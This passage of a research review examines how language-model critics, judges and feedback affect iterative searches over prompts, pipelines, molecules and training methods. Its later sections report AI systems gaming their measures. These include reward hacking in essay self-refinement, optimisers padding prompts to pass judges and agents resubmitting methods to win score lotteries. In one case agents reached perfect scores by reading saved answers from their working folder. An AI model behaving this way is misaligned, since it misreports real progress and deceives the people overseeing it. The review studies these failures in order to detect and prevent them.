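| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 |

Guesses with higher stated confidence tended to rank better. This was clearest for Gemma, although its probabilities were further from the truth than Qwen's. A search could use such confidence to decide which proposals to test first, but not which to leave untested.

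Pan and colleagues tested whether the rationales mattered by replaying 754 mutations. They kept the parent candidate, the words already tried and the instructions the same, but either removed the inherited rationale or replaced it with an unrelated one or filler of the same length.

| Genuine rationale compared with | Estimated difference in rank | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated rationale | 73 places worse | 5 better to 477 worse |
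| Filler | None | 242 better to 138 worse |
| No rationale | 50 places worse | 0 to 279 worse |

None of the estimates favours the genuine rationale, and the intervals exclude a benefit of more than about 250 places. Ranks in the game ran to almost 80,000, so a gain of 250 places is small early in a search. Near the end, it could mean reaching rank 50 instead of rank 300, and an advantage of that size over filler could have gone undetected.

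The self-reports didn't become more accurate over the course of the search either. Surviving candidates' reports were no more accurate than those of eliminated candidates, and accuracy didn't carry over from parent to offspring. Selection acted on the words, and nothing in the loop rewarded an accurate estimate.

These results cover a narrow range of cases. The models had only 12 to 14 billion parameters, and a word game may depend more on association than on explicit reasons. The model also wrote each rationale after choosing its words and before learning their rank, so the rationale could not have guided that guess or included its result. A critic usually knows the result before it writes, so the experiment is better evidence about passing on a model's explanations than about criticism in general.

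### When replacing the feedback does harm

In other experiments, wrong or mismatched feedback made results clearly worse. Lee and colleagues tested this in Feedback Descent's molecule experiments with six proteins. In one version, they shuffled the feedback so that each molecule came with comments about a different one.

| Feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
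| None | 8.13 |
| Shuffled | 7.81 |

The version without feedback generated molecules independently, so it also lacked the step-by-step revision. Comparing genuine with shuffled feedback isolates the effect of content better, because the search procedure was the same. In that comparison, genuine feedback improved the result by about two points. In a separate test, a language model compared new molecules with the genuine feedback and a scrambled version. It judged that the molecule followed the genuine feedback 81% of the time, which indicates that the generator was using the feedback.

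Partial shuffling gave less regular results. On two of the three proteins tested, shuffling half of the feedback did less damage than shuffling a quarter, which suggests that luck had a large effect on individual runs.

*LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024) reports a similar pattern in lie detection. GPT-4 criticised another model's predictions, which were then revised. Replacing the critiques with the words "No feedback" removed most of the gain, and critiques shuffled between examples also did significantly worse than correctly matched ones.

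Measurements can matter even more when the generator is revising a program. In *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026), a language model repeatedly revised a policy, the rules a system uses to choose its actions. Performance collapsed when the model had no results from running the policy. Both a raw table of results and a generated analysis of them led to high scores, but the analysis gave steadier progress and needed a quarter of the input text. In *Meta-Harness*, by contrast, Lee and colleagues found that summaries added almost nothing to scores. Condensing the evidence can therefore help or hurt, depending on what information is kept.

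### Facts about the candidate

One possible explanation for these results is that feedback helps when it reports facts from an evaluator rather than a model's guess about the cause. The molecule feedback contained chemical measurements and a binding simulation, while GPT-4's complaints about counting "a" and "an" were guesses. MADE also fits this explanation, since its feedback came from checking each chart against specific requirements.

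But this can't be the whole explanation, because the answer key in Melcer and colleagues' experiments also contained facts, and replacing them did no detectable harm. The difference may be that a binding simulation describes the molecule the generator is about to change, whereas the answer to a science question describes only that question. The generator has to change a prompt that will be used on other questions, so it takes a guess to get from the mistake to a change in the prompt. General advice about format is often the safest guess, and it doesn't depend on the answer key being right.

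*BenchTrace* (2026) offers some evidence that correct diagnosis helps. It tested whether agents that reflected on a failure avoided it later. Agents that noticed the failure, found the step where it occurred and identified the cause were significantly more likely to avoid it. Those that only noticed the failure did no better, and those that found the right step but not the right cause did worse. These results are correlations, and failures that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to avoid.

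Better access to facts could also improve a critic's diagnosis. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) reports that a critic wrote more specific feedback when it could see the state of the task as well as the dialogue.

None of these experiments compares facts with guesses in the same search, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. A direct test would run four versions of the search with the same generator, budget and selection rule but different feedback: measurements of the candidate, a critic's diagnosis, and each of these shuffled between candidates. If shuffling worsens the results only for measurements, the search can drop the critic and pass the measurements directly to the generator.

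Testing whether a critique's content matters would take many complete searches, since even 30 runs per version can miss a moderate effect. Replaying frozen steps, as Pan and colleagues did, gives hundreds of paired comparisons from a few searches. The experimenter could then use complete searches only to check whether any difference lasts.

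## When a critic makes the search worse

Testing whether a critic improves the search at all requires a baseline without one. Swapping a critique for a wrong or unrelated one can show only whether its content matters. In November 2026, Du and colleagues published a comparison with a no-critic baseline for searches over machine-learning pipelines. Guidance from a small model usually led to a worse result than picking pipelines at random.

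### The four-arm audit

A pipeline here is a recipe for making predictions from a table of data. Du and colleagues built 96 pipelines by combining eight families of models, four ways of transforming the data and three sets of training options. They trained and scored all of them on each dataset before any search began. Every search on a dataset therefore chose from the same pipelines with the same scores, and testing another critic required no further training.

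The scores are AUCs ("area under the curve"). A pipeline's AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Each search had eight rounds. Picking a pipeline revealed its AUC on validation data, which the search used to choose its incumbent. A separate test AUC, hidden until the end, measured the final incumbent. The audit compared four versions of the search, called arms:

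| Arm | How it picks the next pipeline |
|---|---|
| No critic | At random from the untried pipelines |
| Second random search | The same, with different random draws |
| Real critic | A language model reads the results so far, writes an assessment and names an untried pipeline |
| Oracle | Takes the untried pipeline with the best validation score |

The oracle shows how much perfect guidance could help. The critic's effect is the difference in final test AUC between the real-critic and no-critic arms, averaged over eight runs.

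### Losses with a small critic

When the critic was Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, the search did worse than random search on seven of the eight datasets, typically by about 0.03 in AUC. The largest loss was 0.245 on ADULT, a set of US census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, where random search reached an AUC of 0.93 and the critic-guided search reached only 0.68. The one gain was 0.006, on a credit dataset. A test across all eight datasets gave a p-value of 0.008, so the overall loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

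Badly formatted answers don't explain the losses. When the model failed to name an untried pipeline, the program picked one at random. This never happened in 64 rounds on ADULT, but it happened 18 times on the credit dataset, where the critic did no harm.

In one recorded search on ADULT, the critic first picked a pipeline that used LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. It scored 0.930 on the validation data, about as high as any pipeline could. In every later round the critic repeated that LightGBM had done well, but its next seven picks scored 0.927, 0.926, 0.922, 0.928, 0.902, 0.880 and 0.651. The search still ended well because it kept its first pipeline. A search that started with a weak pipeline and then made picks like the last one would have finished far below random search.

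In a separate run on ADULT, asking the critic to reason step by step cut the loss from 0.278 to 0.041. Combining five answers per round gave a loss of 0.071 and took five times as many model calls. Random search, which makes no model calls, reached a lower loss than any of these.

### Stronger critics and longer searches

Du and colleagues then tried six more critics on up to six of the datasets:

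| Critic | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.245 | 0.006 |
| Ministral 3B (2025) | 0.210 | 0.000 |
| Ministral 8B (2025) | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

The very large losses occurred only with the 2024 8B model and the 3B model. Size alone doesn't explain this, since a newer 8B model did far less harm, and the 70B model still did worse than random search on five of six datasets. Du and colleagues chose these datasets partly because the first critic had done badly on them, so the table can't show how often critics do harm. It also includes no model from 2026, and a current frontier model would probably do less damage.

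A larger search also removed most of the harm. With 250 pipelines and 20 rounds, the original 8B critic gained 0.0003 on ADULT instead of losing 0.245, and its loss on a software-defect dataset fell from 0.080 to 0.004. Pipelines and rounds changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The extra rounds seem the more likely cause, because in another test with the number of rounds held fixed, a simulated critic that always gave bad advice did more harm with 250 pipelines than with 96.

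### How far the result reaches

The critic had very little to gain in this experiment. Even the oracle beat random search by less than 0.01 on every dataset, and by only 0.0013 on ADULT. Eight random picks from 96 pipelines have a 91% chance of including at least one of the best 24, so random search is hard to beat if many of those 24 score almost the same. A critic could help much more in a search where excellent programs are rare.

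The size of the loss also varied widely. The worst results came from deterministic decoding, where the model always gives its most probable answer, so repeated runs can repeat the same bad choices. Random sampling reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. In another set of runs on ADULT, with ten rounds instead of eight, the same 8B critic lost only 0.0002. The figure of 0.245 therefore shows what can go wrong but is a poor estimate of the usual loss.

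The audit also didn't isolate the effect of the critique, because the same model call wrote the critique and chose the next pipeline. That would need another arm in which the same model chose a pipeline without first writing a critique.

On other tasks, the same 8B critic made no measurable difference to credit scoring or to two searches over text-classification methods, and it slightly improved the choice of forecasting methods and document-retrieval settings. Du and colleagues suggest that the critic does harm when its priors about what works don't fit the task, but they haven't tested this directly, for example by hiding the pipelines' names.

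### Random errors are cheap and consistent errors are not

To find out which kinds of error matter, Du and colleagues deliberately added errors to a search that had nearly ideal guidance, a method called *fault injection*. They replaced a share of the search's choices with random pipelines, the worst untried pipeline, or the worst untried pipeline similar to the incumbent.

Replacing the critic's choices with random ones lowered AUC by at most 0.005, even when every choice was replaced. A search with only random choices is the same as a search without a critic, and a poor choice only uses up a round.

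Consistently bad picks can't displace the incumbent either, but they miss the good pipelines that random picks would sometimes find. Always picking the worst pipeline led to a loss of 0.019 to 0.093, depending on the dataset. The search still tolerated many bad picks. On three datasets, the loss first exceeded 0.01 when bad picks replaced 60% of the choices. The threshold was 90% on five datasets and 100% on one. With good guidance, one to three useful rounds were enough to get close to the best result, so an eight-round search could waste most of the others.

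On ADULT, the search lost 0.084 when it always picked the worst pipeline and 0.245 when it used the real critic. No eight picks should be worse than the eight worst pipelines, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how the search started. Their losses aren't directly comparable.

### When guidance pays

Du and colleagues express the balance between good and bad advice as a condition. Suppose each round is one of three kinds:

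- With probability $q$, the critique is good, and the search gets the best of $m$ random draws.
- With probability $\beta$, the critique is misleading, and the round can't improve the incumbent.
- Otherwise the critique makes no difference, and the round is worth one random draw.

The average number of random draws that a round is worth is then

$$qm + \beta \cdot 0 + (1 - q - \beta) \cdot 1 = 1 + q(m-1) - \beta$$

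A round of random search is worth exactly one draw, so guidance provides more draws on average only if

$$q(m-1) > \beta$$

Suppose one critique in five is good ($q = 0.2$) and a good one is worth three random draws ($m = 3$). Then $q(m-1) = 0.4$, so the critic can help only if fewer than 40% of its critiques are misleading. If 30% are, eight rounds are worth 8.8 random draws on average. If 50% are, they are worth 7.2, and the search would do better without the critic.

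Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a benefit, because each further draw is less likely to improve the result than the one before. The extra draws from good critiques can therefore add less than the draws lost to misleading ones would have. Comparing single rounds shows how much this matters. Let $F$ be the share of candidates that are no better than the incumbent. A random draw improves on the incumbent with probability $1 - F$, and a good critique does so with probability $1 - F^m$. A round with the critic is therefore more likely to bring an improvement than a random one exactly when

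$$q(1 - F^m) + (1 - q - \beta)(1 - F) > 1 - F$$

which simplifies to

$$\beta < q\,(F + F^2 + \dots + F^{m-1})$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $m = 3$, the limit on misleading critiques depends on how easy it is to find an improvement:

| Chance that a random candidate beats the incumbent | Highest tolerable share of misleading critiques |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 39% |

The 40% limit is therefore nearly right when improvements are rare but much too lenient when they are common. Early in a search, random picks often bring improvements, so a critic has to be more reliable to be worth following.

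The condition is hard to apply, since Du and colleagues didn't measure $q$, $m$ or $\beta$ for any real critic. It also assumes that each critique is right or wrong independently of the others. If 40% of critiques were misleading, eight misleading ones in a row would occur less than once in a thousand searches. But a model that is consistently wrong about the task could give the same misleading critique in every round.

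### Gates and detectors

One defence is to stop following the critic after it gives bad advice. Du and colleagues tested a *validation gate*, which checks the score of the last pipeline chosen on the critic's advice. If that score is close enough to the incumbent's, the next critique can guide the search. Otherwise the program ignores that critique and picks the next pipeline at random. The gate needs no training, but it acts only after the search has used a round on a bad pipeline.

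Across eight datasets, the gated search scored 0.0003 AUC below random search on average, with a 95% interval from 0.0014 below to 0.0007 above. A more complex gate, which became more lenient when the validation scores were unreliable, did no better.

They also trained a detector on about 3,840 search steps, half of which were deliberately bad. Its inputs are the last pipeline's score, how that score compares with the incumbent's, and how much of the search is over. A version retrained on a real critic's steps separated harmful steps from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.98 on datasets left out of its training. However, a step counted as harmful only if it failed to beat the incumbent, and the detector's inputs already include that comparison, so the task was easier than the AUC suggests.

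In complete searches on six datasets, a simple gate that switched to a random pick after any step without improvement did slightly better than the detector:

| Search | Average AUC relative to random search |
|---|---|
| Critic alone | −0.00541 |
| Critic with simple gate | +0.00046 |
| Critic with learned detector | −0.00015 |

Both recovered roughly what the critic had lost, but neither guarantees that the search will at least match random search on every dataset. In these runs the critic alone lost only about 0.005, so the results don't show whether a gate would prevent a loss as large as the one on ADULT. If a search only matches random picking, its critic adds nothing, and removing it would save the model calls. A gate makes more sense when the critic sometimes helps a lot.

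Du and colleagues also tried to identify harmful critics in advance by counting how often their picks scored below the incumbent in a few trial rounds. This failed because a strong critic finds an excellent pipeline almost at once, so nearly all its later picks score lower.

Testing several candidates per round offers some protection against a bad critic, without requiring anyone to assess the critic first. When a simulated critic always gave bad advice, a search that tested one candidate at a time lost more than 0.002 on nine of 12 datasets, while a search that tested several at once lost that much on only one.

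### Critics that interrupt an agent

A critic can do more damage when it steers a single attempt, because there is no saved best solution to fall back on. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes a small critic trained to predict when an AI agent was about to fail, which it did with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

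On HotpotQA, the critic's interruptions lowered the success rate of agents based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%, even with the least harmful version of the critic. The best version had no effect on agents based on GLM-4.7 and lowered the success rate of those based on Qwen3-8B by about two points. Better timing made little difference. With one version of the critic, the Qwen agent succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 49% when equally frequent interruptions came at random and 57% with no interruptions.

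Interruptions can rescue an attempt that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that fail without the critic, $r$ the share of those that it rescues, and $d$ the share of the successful ones that it spoils. The change in the success rate is $pr - (1-p)d$, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{d}{r + d}$$

In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, the Qwen agent failed 89% of the time. The critic turned about 12% of the failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures. With those rates, the formula predicts that the critic helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The agent's failure rate was above that threshold, and the success rate rose by 2.8 points in the full test of 202 tasks, as predicted. However, the pilot had only about five successes per run, so its estimate of $d$, the share of successes the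 critic spoils, was rough.

Choosing between finished attempts could help more than interrupting them. On HotpotQA, Vasudev and colleagues calculate that interruptions would add only 4 to 8 points even if the critic predicted failures perfectly. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11 points.

### Searches that a critic improves

*REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) reports clear benefits from a critic in searches for programs that control simulated machines, such as a lunar lander. The critic is given an image of how a program behaved and writes a diagnosis, then a separate model call revises the program. The version without a critic had the same total number of model calls and used the calls not needed for diagnosis to write more programs.

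With a budget of 100 calls, the search typically reached the target in 13, 20 and 24 calls on the three tasks with a critic, and in 28, 46 and 43 without one. The critic mainly made the search faster, since the final scores on the lunar lander were similar with and without it. With a budget of only 20 calls, the critic gave no measurable benefit on the one task tested.

Wang also gave the critic the wrong picture or a blank one, on a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum:

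| What the critic saw | Average calls to reach the target |
|---|---|
| The correct picture | 5.5 |
| A blank picture | 9.5 |
| A picture of another program | 14.7 |
| No critic | 10.3 |

The correct picture clearly helped. A critic with the wrong picture seems to have been worse than no critic, but with ten runs per version, that difference could be due to chance.

A model's reflections can also help in the kind of search that Du and colleagues studied. *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) describes a search over machine-learning algorithms and their settings. Across ten datasets, the full system had an average rank of 1.1, compared with 1.7 without reflection, though ranks don't show how large the improvements were. The gap was widest after 110 rounds, when the model had far more results to learn from than in an eight-round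 search.

### Choosing a fair baseline

Two experiments on revising answers reached opposite conclusions because they used different baselines. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) compared revision with and without a critique. Even a critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved the average result on all five benchmarks, for example by about 10 points in planning meetings. However, the critic added text that the baseline didn't have to generate.

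*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested two methods in which a model criticised or reflected on its answer to a maths problem and then tried again. The baseline used the same number of tokens to generate independent answers and took the most common one. The two methods did worse than the baseline in all 12 comparisons, by 3.6 to 10.1 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. The models were small, and no scorer told them whether an answer was right. Still, a critic can improve a revision and be a worse use of tokens than sampling more answers.

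The baseline also has to start from the same configuration as the model. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, 2026) tested a language model that suggests training settings. The strong start came from a default configuration that the program tested before calling the model. When random search started with the same configuration, the model led by only 0.2 points after two evaluations and was behind after 12.

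In a search that revises candidates, the versions with and without the critic should also both revise the best candidate so far. Yang and Shi (2026) found in *Lineage Is Memory* that doing this, instead of always revising the original, raised accuracy by an average of 24 points across seven tasks. If the version without the critic always revised the original, the critic would get credit for that gain.

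A final score may not show everything a model contributes. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) compares a language model with random choices in a search for faster code. Both found code of about the same speed, because one lucky random change was enough to match the language model's result. But 11 of the language model's 20 candidates were usable, compared with three of the random ones. That difference could have affected the result on a harder task.

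The comparison should also use the budget planned for the real search. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of search strategies changed with the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one starting program was the best with 40. An audit of eight rounds is therefore weak evidence about how a critic will affect a search of 200 rounds.

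## How repeated optimisation exploits noise and the judge's weaknesses

Errors in the scores have far more chances to affect which candidates survive in a search of 200 rounds than in a search of eight. The reported score can then rise while the candidates stay the same or get worse. This happens either because the search keeps candidates that scored well on the test by luck, or because it produces candidates that exploit a weakness in the judge.

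### The best of many equal candidates

Suppose a search tests 100 prompts on 50 questions each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. Each score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so some prompts will score well above 70% by luck. The best prompt typically gets 43 questions right, or 86%. On 50 new questions it would get about 35 right, like all the others.

| Equal prompts tested | Typical best score on 50 questions |
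|---|---|
| 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 90% |

Luck inflates the best score less when tests are longer. With 1,000 questions per prompt, the best of 100 prompts would score about 74%. These figures assume that each prompt's luck is independent, but similar prompts tested on the same questions share some of their luck, so their scores vary less.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much selection inflates scores when small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the search kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. When the search used the same 16 questions throughout, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

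Luck had a lot of influence because few rewrites were real improvements. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of them beat the incumbent on the held-out questions, depending on the model and task. Hu and Tang estimate how much of a winner's lead over the rest of its batch is real:

$$\text{real lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2} \times \text{measured lead}$$

Here $s$ is the spread in true quality within the batch and $e$ is the part of the noise that differs between candidates. If $s$ is 2 points and $e$ is 6, a measured lead of 10 points corresponds to a true lead of 1 point on average. In their data with 16 questions, the share of a measured lead that was real ranged from 1% to 51%.

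Established optimisers have the same problem. With 16 validation questions, validation scores overstated the improvement by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2, which searches for both instructions and worked examples.

### OPRO's gap between training and test accuracy

Yang and colleagues found that their optimised instructions often scored 5 to 20 points higher on the training questions than on the test questions. Much of this gap could come from selecting on noise. A search of 200 steps tests up to 1,600 instructions. If all of them were equally good and each was scored on 260 questions, luck alone could put the best score nearly 10 points above their true accuracy.

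But a gap between training and test accuracy doesn't prove that the improvement is unreal, because the training questions may be easier. In the search that found "Let's do the math!", the starting instruction scored 3.6 points higher in training than on the test, although no search had selected it. The winner beat it by 13.8 points in training and 15.5 on the test, so the training scores slightly understated the improvement. A fair check therefore measures both the starting candidate and the winner on new data, and compares the gain there with the gain in training.

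Yang and colleagues don't set aside a validation set by default. In two experiments where they did, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy, so the inflated training scores were still useful for choosing between instructions.

### One loop that found noise and then found real improvements

*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, September 2026) reports using one search system on two versions of the same problem, ranking hotels for people searching on Expedia. The main score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the hotels that people clicked or booked appear near the top.

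In the first version, a language model could rewrite only the training objective, the formula that determines which of the ranking model's mistakes matter. Scores rose steadily on the data used in the search, but on about 60,000 held-out queries the best evolved objective beat the starting one by only 0.0002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Random changes with the same budget transferred at least as well, and ordinary tuning of the standard method beat both.

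When parts of the evolved objectives were removed one at a time, most changed the score by less than 0.005. The search's own test had a margin of error of 0.007 to 0.009, so useful changes were hard to distinguish from lucky ones. Giving the model detailed diagnostic feedback made no measurable difference, and adding expert knowledge made the search faster without increasing the gains that carried over to new data. Only a larger test increased those gains. Going from 1,600 to 6,000 queries halved the noise and tripled them.

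In the second version, the model could also change the input features, the choice of models and how to combine them. All three runs now beat the tuned baseline on held-out queries:

| Ranking system | Search's own data | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pipeline | 0.4218 | 0.4222 |
| Tuned baseline | 0.4330 | 0.4296 |
| Best evolved pipeline | 0.4398 | 0.4352 |

About 70% of the improvement over the starting pipeline remained on held-out data. For ordinary tuning, the figure was about two-thirds, so it also selects on noise.

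Before the second campaign, Patel and Patel built one candidate by hand from published solutions and checked that its gain, 0.013, was clearly larger than the noise. They recommend this check before spending anything on a language model, because the search is useless if the space contains no detectable improvements. The evidence comes from one dataset. The prompts in the second campaign also mentioned which kinds of feature had worked in the hand-built candidate, so the model didn't discover everything itself, but the held-out gains are real.

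### How a judge's preference spreads through a search

A lucky score disappears when someone repeats the test on new questions. An error in the judge's preferences can survive any number of repeats.

Suppose two of eight condolence letters end with a general reflection on grief, and the judge ranks such letters slightly higher. The critic attributes the winners' success to "emotional depth", and in response the generator adds a reflection to every letter in the next batch. The judge scores the whole batch higher, even if bereaved readers would find the endings hollow. Later batches contain no letters without a reflection, so comparing the letters can't show whether the reflections help.

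The critic speeds this up considerably. Suppose a search without a critic repeatedly picks two letters at random and copies the one the judge prefers. If the judge prefers a letter with a reflection to one without 60% of the time, and the letters are otherwise equal, the share with reflections grows from 25% to about 71% in ten rounds. A critic whose feedback mentions the trait can spread it to every letter in one round.

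In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) observed a loop of this kind with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Reward hacking* means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The experiment started from 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, a model scored the essay and suggested changes, then the same model with a different prompt rewrote it. Three human annotators graded each version using the same criteria, and none of them saw two versions from the same sequence.

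With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the final round. The two sets of scores agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores for its later essays were rising.

In one published example with GPT-3.5, the judge asked for an essay to reflect more deeply on how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership. The next draft added a generic ending that began "This experience shaped my understanding of leadership". The judge raised the score for depth from 7 to 9 and listed the reflection as a strength. The scores were noisy as well as biased. In the next round the essay was practically unchanged, but its score for depth fell to 8 and its score for detail fell from 9 to 7.

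The amount of history in the prompt also mattered. The GPT-3.5 judge's scores diverged from the human scores when the judge and writer saw the same number of earlier rounds, but the gap was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Scores from a separate GPT-3.5 judge that saw only one essay at a time also stayed close to the human scores. These models are several generations old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones.

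### Recent searches scored by language models

The same kind of failure still occurs with models from 2026. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had models propose claims about how design choices in neural networks interact, and could check every claim against complete tables of results. Claude Opus 5.5 then optimised the harness around the claim generator, keeping changes that raised an Opus judge's ratings for novelty and quality.

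This harness was compared with simply asking for ten claims, using the benchmarks HPOBench and NAS-Bench-201. The judge's total score can range from 2 to 20.

| Generator and benchmark | True claims | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, HPOBench | 82% → 43% | 8.12 → 9.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, HPOBench | 90% → 42% | 8.17 → 9.96 |
| GPT-6 Astra, HPOBench | 89% → 35% | 8.33 → 8.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, NAS-Bench-201 | 87% → 28% | 8.25 → 8.88 |
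| GPT-6 Astra, NAS-Bench-201 | 69% → 26% | 8.04 → 8.63 |

The optimised instructions banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious", but these were the types most often true. On HPOBench, the resulting claims were also less accurate than ordinary claims of the same type, so the harness's move to riskier types does not fully explain the lower accuracy.

This is one harness from one optimisation run, so it can't show how often judges fail in this way. The judge's scores were noisy here too. When it regraded the same sets of claims, the first and second scores for individual sets were often weakly correlated, although the averages were stable.

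A judge can also reward particular words. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that checks contracts for compliance. An optimiser added a standard preamble, full of terms the judge favoured, to every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding faulty clauses. Wahi's account is a field report on his own systems, and most of its figures come from single runs.

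Singhal and colleagues looked for this problem, which they call *prompt hacking*, in the prompts that PrefPO and TextGrad produced. One prompt asked for at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad changed this to exactly 65. That makes the response more likely to pass an automatic check but restricts it for no good reason. Other prompts banned words that the task allowed.

A GPT-4.1 judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so some of the flags are probably false alarms, and no human checked the labels. Still, the difference between the two optimisers is large enough to take seriously. Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO does better because each edit changes only the losing prompt, so bad changes have fewer chances to build up.

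### Searches with a measurable target

Repeated optimisation works much better when the score measures something close to the actual goal. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a search for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small open models. The search covered ten failures that already had tests, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks.

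For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote training programs and shared their results. Each program had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

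$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

They then took the geometric mean of these shares, so that a method can't score well by exploiting one benchmark. For example, closing 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gives an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

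The top method for every failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues also audited selected methods by having another model try to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns. These methods helped on almost every failure and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

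For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the human idea. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't see results and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The held-out benchmarks and audits provide better evidence that the methods work than the size of the agents' lead does.

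The agents also tried to exploit noise. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these repeats reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

A computed score is not always a safe target. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues had agents optimise code for graphics processors and for algorithm contests. In 73.8% of the graphics-processor cases and 46.8% of the contest cases, the easily computed score that guided the search improved without any gain on the real task. In Wahi's contract tests, agents scored 100% after finding saved answers in their working folder, but 68.1% without access to the files. The cheating was discovered because the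 agents had passed a test whose saved answer wrongly marked an ordinary full stop as a violation. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible tests, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Many research tasks have no benchmark that could play this role. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on such tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The success with ten measurable failures doesn't answer this concern, because it depended on having good tests at the start.

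### When the candidates become alike

Successful searches often narrow to one approach. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used a form of preference training. The variety of methods declined slightly over a run while the scores kept improving.

This kind of convergence can be harmless. Patel and Patel's three pipeline runs also settled on similar features and combinations of models, and their improvements transferred. Convergence is more dangerous when the search settles on something the judge wrongly rewards. On NAS-Bench-201, one type of claim rose from 3% of Sonnet's output to 74% under Yang and Shi's judge-optimised harness. On HPOBench, every claim from the optimised harness was of a single type, so a critic would have had nothing to compare.

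It is uncertain whether forcing variety helps. Chen and colleagues ran two extra searches that accepted a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. The winning methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In the audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

### Fresh held-out data

Testing on new data is the best-supported safeguard against selection on noise. Hu and Tang tested the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that the search had never used for selection. This removed the average bias, but a single estimate of the improvement was still off by about 6 points. A held-out set this small can therefore reveal a false gain of 20 points, but not a false gain of 3 points.

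Wahi's largest test had 19 held-out cases. Performance rose by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones, which he considers good evidence that the improvement generalised. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and rerunning a test with nothing changed often changed the result by one case.

Held-out data is also no longer an independent test once it has influenced a choice. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to audit, so they treat the audits as the real test.

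*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for scarce data called SIREN, which takes the final shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in two. In each split, one part determines how much weight each candidate gets, and the other measures performance with those weights. Averaging over the splits estimates how well the shortlist and the selection rule work together, but it doesn't give an unbiased score for one particular winner.

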